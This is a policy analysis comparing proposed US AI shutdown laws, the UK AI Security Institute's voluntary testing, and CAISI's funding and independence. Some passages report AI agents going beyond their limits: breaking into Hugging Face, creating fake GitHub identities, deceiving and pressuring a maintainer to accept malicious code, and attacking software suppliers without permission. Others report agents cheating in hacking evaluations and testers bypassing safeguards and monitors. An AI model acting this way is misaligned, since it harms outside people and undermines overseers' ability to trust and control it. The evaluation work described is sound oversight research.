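The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would give a different shutdown power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on July 23, 2026, the same day as the FRONTIER Act.

| | FRONTIER Act, section 8 | AI Kill Switch Act |
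|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence |
| Trigger | An imminent catastrophic risk | An incident that has already occurred |
| Scale of harm | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage | At least 10 deaths or $100 million of damage; no minimum for loss of control, resisting shutdown or hiding from monitoring |
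| First appeal | Request within 10 days, decision within 30 | Request within 48 hours, decision within 5 days |
| Expiry | 45 days, then 90, renewable | None |
| Maximum fine for disobeying | $10 million a day | $20 million a day |
| Prison | Up to 10 years | None |

The bill's best feature is its requirement that companies maintain the technical ability to cut off users and shut a system down. The FRONTIER Act has no such requirement, although an order is useless if the developer can't carry it out. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, said no current law guarantees that ability, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). CISA would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a system down or switching users to an earlier version. For a hospital that relied on the model, switching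 to an earlier version would be much less disruptive than losing access entirely.

Homeland Security could subpoena documents and testimony, and would have to verify that a company had obeyed an order. Under the bill, a developer that appealed to the Secretary would get an answer sooner than under the FRONTIER Act, but would lose the appeal if the Secretary didn't respond within five days. The developer could then go to a federal appeals court, and could apparently go there without appealing to the Secretary first. Because an order would have no expiry date, the government would never have to justify it again unless the developer challenged it.

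The trigger has a serious gap because it excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". A week before the sponsors introduced the bill, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. The government could argue that the agents left the structured test when they entered another company's network, but OpenAI could plausibly dispute that. The bill also covers only companies that sell access to the technology and earn at least $500 million a year from it. One of the models in the attack was unreleased, so it might fall outside the bill for that reason too. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could restrict such a model before any incident.

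The two bills would conflict if Congress passed both as written. The AI Kill Switch Act does not refer to section 8, so the FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause would bar Homeland Security from acting on an imminent catastrophic risk. The department could still issue orders over past incidents that no longer threatened a catastrophe.

### The two House plans of November 2026

Two more plans came out on November 19. Representatives Sara Jacobs (D-Calif.), Celeste Maloy (R-Utah) and Don Beyer (D-Va.) published one of them, an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) lists safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and outside checks on developers' work. Jacobs said officials could stop models that posed "a serious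 and immediate danger". If the bill used those words, they might cover smaller harms than the FRONTIER Act does, but they would refer more clearly to near-term danger.

Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the plan would also let states adopt stronger protections. Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text.

The same day, Representative Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. In August, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) had reported that another of the bill's sponsors, Virginia Democrat Suhas Subramanyam, wanted to add rules on containing models after the attack on Hugging Face. Such rules might prevent some of the emergencies that section 8 is meant to deal with.

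One of the two November plans would reportedly let officials order corrections, which could be more useful than a power to stop models. Such orders would fill the gap that the July version of the FRONTIER Act leaves for serious weaknesses that don't yet threaten a catastrophe. An official could, for example, give a developer 30 days to improve its monitoring while the model stays in use. Because such an order is much less disruptive than a suspension, officials could reasonably issue it earlier and on weaker evidence. The September draft in the Senate, which would have let the government block certain models, could have benefited from a similar step before a block.

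Developers would still need a hearing and access to a court. A badly chosen correction, such as a filter that blocks thousands of harmless programming requests, could hurt a company for much longer than a 90-day order would.

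## What the UK institute does without regulatory power

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has none of the powers in these bills, so it cannot demand a model, fine a developer or delay a release. Leading American developers have still let it test their models before launch for most of its three years. Its record is therefore the best available evidence of how much a government can learn from voluntary testing.

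### Money, tools and access

AISI is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Like CAISI, it has no statute of its own. Transformer put its staff at more than three times CAISI's and its funding at almost six times CAISI's. CAISI's funding is about $15 million this year, which implies an annual budget of a little under $90 million for AISI. AISI also runs a grant programme, the Alignment Project, which by February 2026 had £27 million from several partners and was funding 60 research projects.

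Some of AISI's influence comes from software it gives away. Its main tool, Inspect, runs tests on a model, supplying the prompts and tools and grading the answers. AISI released it in April 2024 and has since added programs for containing agents during a test and for reading the long records they leave. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, including some in the United States. Shared software makes results easier to compare and repeat, but an error in Inspect could affect many countries' tests at once.

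AISI has no legal right to enter a developer's premises and needs the developer's consent to see a closed model early. It signed a research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and announced a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026, covering dangerous capabilities and safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic have given its testers deeper access than customers get. In July 2026, AISI described attacking the internal monitors that frontier companies use to catch a model misbehaving while their own staff use it, which is closer to an inspection than to a product test.

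### What its testers have found

Until late 2025, AISI shared its results mainly within government and with the companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. That December it published the trends report, which drew on two years of tests of more than 30 models. The testers found ways past the safeguards of every system they tried, but doing so was getting harder. The time they needed to find a general bypass of the biological safeguards rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, roughly a 40-fold increase.

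The institute's publications since then cover a wide range. These are some of the main results:

| Date | Subject | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Safeguards of the best-defended systems | An automated technique could still produce general bypasses |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, hacking | The first model to complete one of AISI's simulated network attacks from start to finish |
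| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5, hacking | The second model to do so |
| July 2026 | Open-weight models, hacking | Two leading ones matched closed models released four to seven months earlier |
| July 2026 | Cheating in tests | Present in all of AISI's evaluations of hacking ability |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, in simulations | Attacked software suppliers without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models |
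| October 2026 | Open-weight protein models trained without dangerous data | The filtering worked, but further training might undo it |

CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind the American frontier, based on an average across five subjects. AISI's open-weight result covers the same model but measures only hacking. Through most of 2025 AISI had found a gap of six to ten months, so the gap in hacking seems to be closing. The hacking figure is more useful than CAISI's average to a government deciding how long its hospitals have to prepare.

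AISI also found that the usual caps on how much computing an agent may use affect its measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks it can solve, and even how quickly frontier models appear to improve. If a law set a pass mark without fixing the computing allowance, whoever ran the test could determine much of the result by choosing the allowance. The cheating result means that a score also needs checking against a record of what the model did, because some successes may not be real.

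Transformer found that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list multiple vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. This is good evidence that AISI finds real problems. It is weaker evidence that CAISI does not, because in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, and the companies may have left out its findings for related reasons.

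### The incident of July 2026

In a routine hacking test, AISI found 19 instances of agents taking unsanctioned action on the live internet. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the seven models tested had internet access and that the filters against hacking misuse were switched off. AISI's technical paper, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted on his blog, covers 122 attempts at two challenges between July 25 and 28.

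Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) attributes 17 of the actions to Claude Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and pressured the person who had to approve it. Liu and Gold reported for CNN that AISI said it had not seen a model deceive real people in this way before. The attempts failed, and AISI knew of no harm.

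The researchers traced all the actions to a few connected behaviours, so the ratio of 19 to 122, about 16%, reflects how persistent the agents were more than how often the problem would recur. It is not the share of attempts that went wrong.

In April, AISI's engineers put an agent in a sealed environment on their research platform. Despite their countermeasures, it worked out the institute's name, the identity of a person running it, and a partial history of AISI's research. In December 2025, the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* said that no model had shown harmful behaviour spontaneously in AISI's tests.

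AISI handled the aftermath well. It disclosed the incident within about a week, worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left, and notified the users the agents had contacted. Dunton reports in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* that AISI planned to monitor future tests live, which it said would have revealed the behaviour sooner. In September, it published the simulations of GPT-6 Astra, which test for the same kind of attack without putting anyone at risk. On October 1, it described changes to its test environment and the work still to do. But a well-funded institute with three years' experience had been running dangerous agents on the open internet without watching them live. A new American testing office would probably make similar mistakes, and a mandate would give it more opportunities to make them.

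### Who acts on the results

AISI's findings reach ministers quickly. After it tested Mythos Preview in April, AI minister Kanishka Narayan publicly called the model the most capable at hacking that AISI had evaluated, according to City AM's *AI security officials test Anthropic cyber threat*. Finance chiefs from the Bank of England and the Treasury arranged to discuss the threat. In *AI cyber threats*, an open letter dated April 15, ministers Kendall and Jarvis (2026) warned businesses that AI models were becoming able to do hacking work that had required rare expertise. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cybersecurity agency, published his own warning at about the same time.

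The test had limits. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* notes that AISI had given the model explicit instructions and access to the simulated network. The ministers' advice to take cybersecurity more seriously would have been sensible whatever the test's exact result.

AISI and the NCSC have also jointly published guidance for defenders on using frontier models, and since October they have been planning together how the government should respond to a serious incident involving AI agents. AISI benefits from personal ties to political leaders too. Jade Leung, its former chief technology officer, became its vice-chair in September while advising the prime minister's AI Taskforce on security, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). CAISI has nobody in a comparable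 position, although moving its senior staff to the White House might change that. But in either country, testers with such ties may find it harder to publish inconvenient findings.

Developers have changed safeguards because of AISI's work. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* describes accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic gave in 2025 of their collaborations with AISI and CAISI. OpenAI said AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse, some of which led to engineering fixes. Anthropic said one general bypass of its safeguards had prompted it to redesign them, because patching that flaw alone would have left others of the same kind. Both companies want to look responsive, but their accounts are specific enough to be believable.

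Despite the fixes, AISI's testers recently got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times feature from May. Six hours of specialist work is a real obstacle for an amateur but a modest one for a criminal group.

Examples of AISI stopping or delaying a release are much harder to find. Anthropic had already decided on its own to hold back Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, and AISI's result supported that decision. The clearest limit of voluntary testing may be that AISI cannot make a developer delay a release. Developers will gladly fix flaws that someone else finds for free, but a delay costs them money.

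### Forty days without the newest model

On September 1, 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first giving it to AISI. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relays a Financial Times report that this was the first major model withheld from AISI before launch, and that comparable American organisations had received it. British officials feared Washington would become the only place reviewing frontier models, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

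On September 24, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK AI Security Institute until American officials had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official said the government made the request "because they're American companies" and because it wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners.

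The White House reversed the request on about October 11, after Narayan lobbied against it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days without access, starting from the Politico report. For Mythos 5.1, the gap was about 40 days from its release. On October 12, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation of models. Narayan was careful about how long this would last, telling Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

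The American policy had some logic, because it is reasonable to fix flaws in government networks before more people get a model that can find them. But AISI has secure facilities and a good record of finding weaknesses, so excluding it probably delayed some of the fixes. A few days' head start for American agencies would have addressed most of the concern.

### Where British legislation stands

Labour won the 2024 election after promising "binding regulation on the handful of companies" that develop the most powerful models. Ritchie argued in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that it was time to keep the promise. In November AISI still had no power to compel access, and granting that power would take new legislation. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a parliamentarian asked ministers in a letter published by UK Parliament whether voluntary commitments were still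 enough or whether they were considering statutory requirements.

In October the UK government said it would consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and related rules to deal with AI risks to essential services such as hospitals and utilities. This could include a way to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. Ministers have not settled the details, and the ideas they announced do not include a right for AISI to test models.

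The AI Security Institute (AISI) has not publicly asked for regulatory power. It wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was not trying to mandate requirements and wanted to help the industry develop good practice, which could later inform formal standards. Its tone has since become more urgent. Its directors wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham at the end of November. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), AISI said that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work for more powerful systems. Burnham called for a G20 agreement in 2027.

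A British law requiring AISI to test models before they are sold in Britain would have had limited effect in September, because Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations. Nor could such a law make an American company disobey its own government. It could still stop companies from selling untested models to British customers, and it would protect AISI from a future minister who lost interest.

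### The American agreement and the wider network

The US and UK institutes signed an agreement in April 2024 to test models jointly, share research and access to models, and exchange staff. It led to the joint reports later that year and to the test of Kimi K3 in July 2026. But the agreement is a memorandum of understanding, which neither side can enforce. It also did not stop another part of the US government from asking developers to withhold their models from AISI, so CAISI apparently could not protect the partnership.

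Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar institutes in ten other countries, including France and Japan, often set up with British help. Many of them belong to what is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members ran a joint exercise in 2025 on testing AI agents for fraud, hacking and leaks of sensitive information, and met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue work on common methods. AISI also has separate agreements with Australia and Germany. The network makes tests more consistent but gives no member a right of access to models. An institute in a country without a frontier developer depends even more on American goodwill than AISI does.

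An American testing mandate could improve AISI's position if Congress wrote it with allies in mind. The US agency would have a legal right to access every covered model and could invite AISI to join its tests, but it would need clear authority to share the developers' trade secrets. Congress would also have to deal with export controls, since the terms of Secretary Lutnick's June letter would have covered AISI's British testers. A standing exemption for allied testers would fix this. In The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026), the policy researcher Helen Toner objected that the controls cut off allied governments just when they should have been using the models for defence.

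If Congress mandated testing without mentioning AISI, it could easily make things worse. Officials could treat the American test as a step that had to finish before anyone abroad saw the model, as the White House did in September. Two 30-day tests would then take 60 days instead of the 30 they would take if run at the same time, and few developers would wait for the second.

Testing the same model twice is also useful because one institute can catch what the other misses. If each has a 60% chance of finding a particular weakness, and they work independently, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.4² = 84%. The real gain would be smaller because the two share methods and tend to miss the same things. This overlap is a reason to divide the subjects between them and have each recheck only the other's most serious results. Smaller members of the network could then rely on the shared findings.

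Developers might also become less open with AISI once Commerce had the power to punish them. A weakness that an engineer showed to AISI could reach CAISI under the sharing agreement and then support a stop order. This matters more under the FRONTIER Act than under a mandatory government test. If American officials tested every model themselves, a developer would gain little by hiding a flaw from AISI. Under the FRONTIER Act, those officials would mostly read reports, so AISI might see flaws that Commerce could not, and a cautious lawyer might advise the developer to show AISI less. The two governments could agree to use AISI's findings only for fixing problems, except where there was an imminent danger.

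### Trust, and who chooses what to test

The argument for leaving AISI without powers is that companies show more to a tester that has no regulatory power over them. There is some evidence for this. Developers have let AISI attack unfinished safeguards and internal monitors, which few companies would willingly show a regulator. They also seem to tolerate criticism, since AISI published its unwelcome result on GPT-6 Astra two weeks before the government announced that access would continue.

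The European Union offers a rough comparison. The European Commission has legal powers over frontier developers, but it had only "recently gained access" to Anthropic's latest models by mid-June, while AISI had tested Mythos Preview in April. In September, Anthropic gave the EU's cybersecurity agency the older Mythos 5, not 5.1. This is consistent with the theory that legal powers make companies wary, but the Commission could not enforce its rules until August, and AISI had already spent years working with these companies. AISI may get access more because its skilled testers find useful bugs than because it lacks regulatory powers.

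Critics complain that companies decide which models AISI sees, when it sees them, and which safeguards are removed. Outsiders cannot tell how much this distorts AISI's published results, because nobody has to disclose what AISI asked for and did not get. The problem will grow if developers keep their strongest models for internal use, because there will be no launch to prompt them to invite AISI to test.

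September's events weaken both arguments somewhat. AISI lost access to Mythos 5.1 even though it had no power to threaten anyone, and the companies' trust in it did not help once their own government had asked them to wait. It may matter more whether the developers' home country wants foreign testers involved. The more encouraging lesson for Washington is that a technical office with well-paid staff could learn a great deal by consent, and that a legal right to test would be most useful against the few developers that refused.

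AISI could answer part of the complaint without a new law by publishing a yearly list of the models it asked to test, the date it received each one, and whether the developer supplied a version without safeguards. Refusals would then be public, which would put some pressure on companies that care about their reputation. AISI might also lose some goodwill, but if it has to keep refusals quiet to avoid that, it is already less independent than it looks.

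## Whether Commerce has the staff, independence and authority for the work

CAISI has skilled testers but a small budget, no permanent director and no legal power over developers. Most of the proposals would give Commerce much harder work than it does now, and only some include funding for it.

### What CAISI has to spend

Transformer put CAISI's funding for 2026 at about $15 million. Congress appropriated $10 million of that, and the rest is half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which mainly pays for upgrades to federal computer systems. ABC News counted only the appropriation, which is probably why the gap with the UK institute looks larger in its report than in Transformer's.

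CAISI's regular appropriation has been $10 million for three years running, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. In an April 2026 letter to members of the House, 26 organisations asked for more, noting that Congress had given NIST, CAISI's parent agency, $1.85 billion, of which $55 million was for AI. CAISI therefore gets about half a percent of NIST's budget.

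| Source | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Regular appropriation | $10 million a year | Money CAISI has |
| Appropriation plus loan, 2026 | About $15 million | Money CAISI has; the loan covers two years |
| H.R. 9363 | $20 million a year | Authorised if the bill passes |
| Great American AI Act draft | $100 million a year | Never introduced as a whole |
| FRONTIER Act | A registration fee | No appropriation authorised for the new office |

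An authorisation only gives Congress permission to spend. The appropriations committees decide each year how much CAISI receives, so even a $100 million authorisation could leave it with $10 million.

Whether $15 million is enough depends on how much testing Commerce must do. Suppose a tester costs $300,000 a year, including benefits and equipment, and a team of ten needs 30 days to test a model. If 20 models a year arrive at random times, two teams would have about a 23% chance of receiving more models in a 30-day period than they can test. Four teams would cut that chance to about 3% and cost $12 million a year.

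That would leave $3 million for computing, standards, studies of Chinese models and everything else. Testing a model on one demanding task could use all of it. Showing a success rate below 0.1% takes 3,000 failed attempts, which would cost $3 million at 100 million tokens per attempt and an assumed price of $10 per million tokens. Developers may supply the computing, as Anthropic promised to do in June, but the thoroughness of a test would then depend partly on the company being tested.

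These figures are only illustrative, but they suggest that CAISI can afford voluntary testing of some models but not mandatory testing of all of them. On the same assumptions, $100 million would easily cover the mandate.

Hiring may be harder than finding the money. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing in July that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources" and that experts can easily earn more in the private sector, FedScoop reported. He wants talented people to serve "tours of duty". CAISI has done this on a small scale. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead alignment work at OpenAI. Transformer writes that many people consider its technical staff among the strongest in Washington. Short tours keep skills current, but testers who expect to return to jobs at AI developers may be reluctant to antagonise them.

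### H.R. 9363

Representative Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) would write CAISI into law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, keeping the abbreviation. The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously on June 25, 2026, but it has apparently gone no further. Like the FRONTIER Act, it will lapse if Congress does not pass it by January 3.

Obernolte himself calls the bill's $20 million a year "insufficient". Roll Call reports that he offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it, acknowledging that nobody yet knew the right amount. Transformer's sources blamed a procedural rule that stops bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee, currently $20 million. The Science Committee's chairman, Brian Babin, promised to work on the figure, and its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported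 the increase. More money has support in both parties, but the Appropriations Committee, which has the most control over it, has yet to agree.

The House Science Committee took up the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), which would let CAISI hire up to 15 experts outside the normal pay rules and pay them as much as the vice president's official salary, roughly $290,000. Paying all 15 at that rate would cost about $4.4 million, less than a quarter of the authorised budget, so CAISI would reach the 15-person cap well before the money ran out. Obernolte offered an amendment to remove the cap but withdrew it.

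The bill would give CAISI's director a place in any White House process on AI policy and the right to send recommendations directly to the National Security Council. This could make a difference, because Executive Order 14409 did not mention CAISI. But the bill expressly denies the director any "regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority". The section would expire five years after enactment.

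Publication would also be optional. An earlier version, the House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), required CAISI to publish its standards and guidelines. The committee's substitute dropped that requirement six days later, but added one that anything CAISI publishes go through NIST's internal review where practicable.

### Three heads in four months

In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, and Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's antipathy toward that company. Ordinary conflict-of-interest rules, such as keeping the director out of certain decisions, can address the reasonable concern about a former Anthropic employee testing Anthropic's rivals. The removal probably discouraged some good candidates, since few people will leave a well-paid job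 for one they might lose within days.

Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. Raman already had a large agency to run. In November, ABC News found that CAISI still had no permanent leader.

In May, between those two departures, Commerce removed a section of its website about the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. It gave no explanation, according to Transformer. The removal made the agreements harder for outsiders to check, but it does not show that anyone cancelled them.

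### The halt to published assessments

The more serious change came in June. Officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross ordered CAISI to pause its public reports while the administration carried out Executive Order 14409, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. CAISI could go on testing and sharing results inside the government.

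The reported reason for withholding the reports was concern that advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. That concern would justify removing details from a report, and perhaps delaying one until software makers had fixed a flaw. It is a weaker reason for withholding every report, including those that find little danger. In its public response, the White House said only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

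The halt was not complete. UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 on July 23, and NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that came out a week after the reported order. Even before the halt, most of the evaluations CAISI had published since its 2025 renaming concerned Chinese models. The order may therefore have changed the public record less than the headlines suggest, but it worsened an existing imbalance. An office that publishes the weaknesses of foreign products but not domestic ones will have trouble persuading other countries that it is neutral.

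Members of both parties have complained. In a letter reprinted in his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, argued that published evaluations help businesses avoid insecure Chinese models and help other researchers improve their own tests. He wanted CAISI to work alongside the NSA and called NIST's experts a trusted resource for the leading developers.

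Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked Secretary Lutnick to justify the removal of Burns, the withdrawn page and the halt. He also objected that recent evaluations of Chinese models had left out propaganda and censorship, which CAISI was supposed to study under the administration's own AI Action Plan. Khanna writes in one part of the letter that Fall resigned, but in another that, according to public reporting, the White House ousted him. The evidence of interference is much stronger for Burns than for Fall.

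The administration described the halt in CAISI's publishing as a pause, but it continued after the stated reason for it had ended. The White House said it had finished the testing framework by August 1, and three months later ABC News was still reporting that CAISI had stopped publishing. By then, former officials said, the administration had asked the center's leaders to report informally to a White House office. Some people think this could bring the center more attention and money. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a test result to please the industry, which is what critics fear.

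The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that cuts to agencies, contradictory aims and openness to outside interests undermine trust in the administration's ability to oversee AI. CAISI's recent history supports much of this argument. The office also has little protection, since the White House needed no vote in Congress to remove its director or stop its reports.

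### CAISI and the new Under Secretary

The FRONTIER Act would give its Under Secretary for AI Security a good deal of authority, which CAISI lacks, but no obvious technical staff like CAISI's. The bill as introduced doesn't mention CAISI or any government-run test, so the Secretary would decide how the two offices relate.

The Secretary could tell CAISI to advise the Under Secretary. CAISI might help decide whether an applicant for an auditor's licence knows how to test a model, or write the published methods that the Secretary would use before a final order. This would be quick and cheap, but CAISI would have to do the extra work on its present budget, and developers would know that what they showed its testers could reach a regulator.

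The two offices could also stay separate, with CAISI running voluntary tests and the Under Secretary reading auditors' reports. That would protect developers' trust in CAISI, but the official who oversees auditors could not easily check their work, and the two offices might reach different conclusions about the same model without either knowing.

The June draft would have made CAISI itself the regulator, putting testers and enforcers together. An agency can do both jobs well. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets the safety standards. But it can buy those cars from a dealer, whereas CAISI needs the developer's help to test an unreleased model.

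H.R. 9363 would make cooperation between the offices harder. Its confidentiality clause would bar federal, state and local governments from regulating a company's related activities using information the company gave CAISI. If Congress passed both bills, a developer could show CAISI evidence that its model was escaping from test environments, then argue that Commerce could not rely on that evidence to suspend the model. The developer might make the same argument about information it was required to report. The earlier version of H.R. 9363 would have weakened that argument by stating that it did not change existing reporting requirements, but the substitute left that statement out.

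The clause would help keep developers open with CAISI. Congress could preserve most of that benefit while adding exceptions for imminent danger and for information that another law already requires developers to report.

The Under Secretary would also need a budget. If ten large developers registered and the office cost $20 million a year, each would owe $2 million a year, assuming Commerce could set the fee that high. A developer that barely qualified as large, with $1 billion of AI spending over three years, would pay about 0.6% of its annual AI spending. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) recovers nearly all its budget from the companies it regulates, so the method is workable. With so few payers, though, one merger or bankruptcy could cause a shortfall, and Congress should be ready to cover it.

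### What happened at the Atomic Energy Commission

Commerce exists largely to help American business. Transformer quotes the department's mission, to "create the conditions for economic growth and opportunity for all communities", and reports that some lawmakers have considered moving CAISI elsewhere because that mission could conflict with safety. In July 2025 President Trump ordered Commerce to set up a programme promoting exports of American AI systems, so a Secretary might have to suspend a model that the department was helping to sell abroad.

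The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had a similar conflict. A 1954 law made it responsible for both encouraging civilian nuclear power and licensing the plants. In 1956 a group of companies wanted to build an experimental reactor, Fermi 1, about 30 miles from Detroit. The AEC's own panel of safety experts reported that there was not yet enough information to be sure the reactor could run safely there. The AEC issued the construction permit anyway and at first kept the report from the public. Ten years later a loose piece of metal blocked coolant flow in the reactor and some of the fuel melted, although nobody was hurt.

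Congress responded to the dispute in 1957 by making the panel permanent and requiring the AEC to publish its reports, but the underlying problem remained. In the early 1970s, some AEC researchers testified that managers had played down their doubts about emergency cooling systems. In 1974, Congress passed a law abolishing the AEC. The new NRC took over licensing, and another agency, which later became part of the Energy Department, took over research and promotion.

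The comparison with Commerce is imperfect. The AEC had spent years and a great deal of public money developing reactors, so admitting that one was unsafe meant criticising its own programme. Commerce does not develop frontier models. In June 2026 it also showed it was willing to take a leading American company's products off the market, which a department that only promotes industry would be unlikely to do. The more likely danger is that Commerce will treat companies unevenly, indulging one it favours and being harsh towards one that has fallen out with the president.

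Splitting an agency does not fully solve the problem either. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, a presidential commission found that some of the AEC's promotional attitude had survived at the NRC. Congress removed most of the promotional language from the Federal Aviation Administration's mandate in 1996, two decades before the agency approved the 737 MAX. A regulator with no interest in an industry's success can also be too cautious, because the public blames it for accidents but rarely for delaying useful products. In 2024 Congress told the NRC to rewrite its mission so that the agency would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power.

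Commerce had a similar conflict until 1987, because the same part of the department both promoted and controlled exports. Congress then required a separate bureau for export controls, now BIS, under its own Senate-confirmed under secretary. Both sides still answer to the Secretary, but the officials who enforce the controls no longer work for the people promoting exports. Congress could do the same for AI, and should at least require Senate confirmation for the new Under Secretary.

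### Energy, the NSA or Homeland Security

The Energy Department has the strongest claim among the alternatives. Besides the nuclear weapons laboratories, it has some of the world's fastest supercomputers and thousands of scientists with security clearances. Its main weakness is a conflict of interest much like Commerce's. Transformer mentions the department's supercomputing agreement with AI companies, and the department wants their models for its own research. It also inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's promotional role, which makes it a somewhat odd choice for avoiding a conflict of interest.

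The NSA is probably the government's best tester of hacking ability, but it is part of the Defense Department, which has been in a bitter dispute with Anthropic. The NSA's work also includes breaking into foreign computers, so when a test reveals an unknown software flaw, the agency may be tempted to keep it secret and use it, while a hospital would want it fixed. Americans would see few of the NSA's findings, and foreign customers would trust them less than NIST's.

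Through CISA, Homeland Security has ties to hospitals, utilities and other companies that an attack would harm, so it is a natural place to coordinate an emergency response. But CISA has little experience with biology or with how developers train models, and it lost about a third of its staff in 2025. Giving CISA the main responsibility for frontier AI would mean rebuilding the agency while creating a new one inside it.

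An independent commission, like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), might not fully protect oversight from politics. Its members would come from both parties and serve fixed terms, but Trump fired an NRC commissioner in June 2025, long before his term ended, and the Supreme Court has grown sceptical of laws that stop presidents from removing such officials. A commission would also take longer to set up than an office inside Commerce, and five members might be slow to agree on what to do about a model that was already causing harm.

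None of these agencies has a clear enough advantage to justify moving CAISI now. A move would disrupt its work for at least a year, and some of its few experts might leave. CAISI can already borrow specialists from the other agencies through its TRAINS task force. H.R. 9363 would allow, but not require, the Secretary to study a transfer within Commerce. The study should be mandatory and also cover transfers to other departments, which the bill leaves out.

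### Testing in one office, orders in another

NIST already has a model for investigating without regulating. Under a 2002 law, it investigates major building failures, such as the 2021 collapse of a block of flats in Surfside, Florida. Its teams can enter the site, inspect records and subpoena evidence. They publish their findings and recommend changes to building codes, but they cannot fine anyone, and people suing for damages cannot use the reports as evidence.

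Congress could give CAISI similar powers over frontier developers, with a right to test models and see records. CAISI would have to pass on evidence of imminent danger, and the Under Secretary and the Secretary would decide what to order. Developers could no longer refuse a test. Their engineers would still deal mainly with other engineers, though, and could discuss an ordinary weakness without expecting a fine.

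Developers would be somewhat less open. NIST's building investigators arrive after a disaster, when there is no product launch to protect, while CAISI would arrive just before a launch. A company's lawyers would certainly sit in on more of the meetings. This loss seems acceptable, because the developers that now cooperate fully would still have reasons to do so, and the others would have to provide at least the basics.

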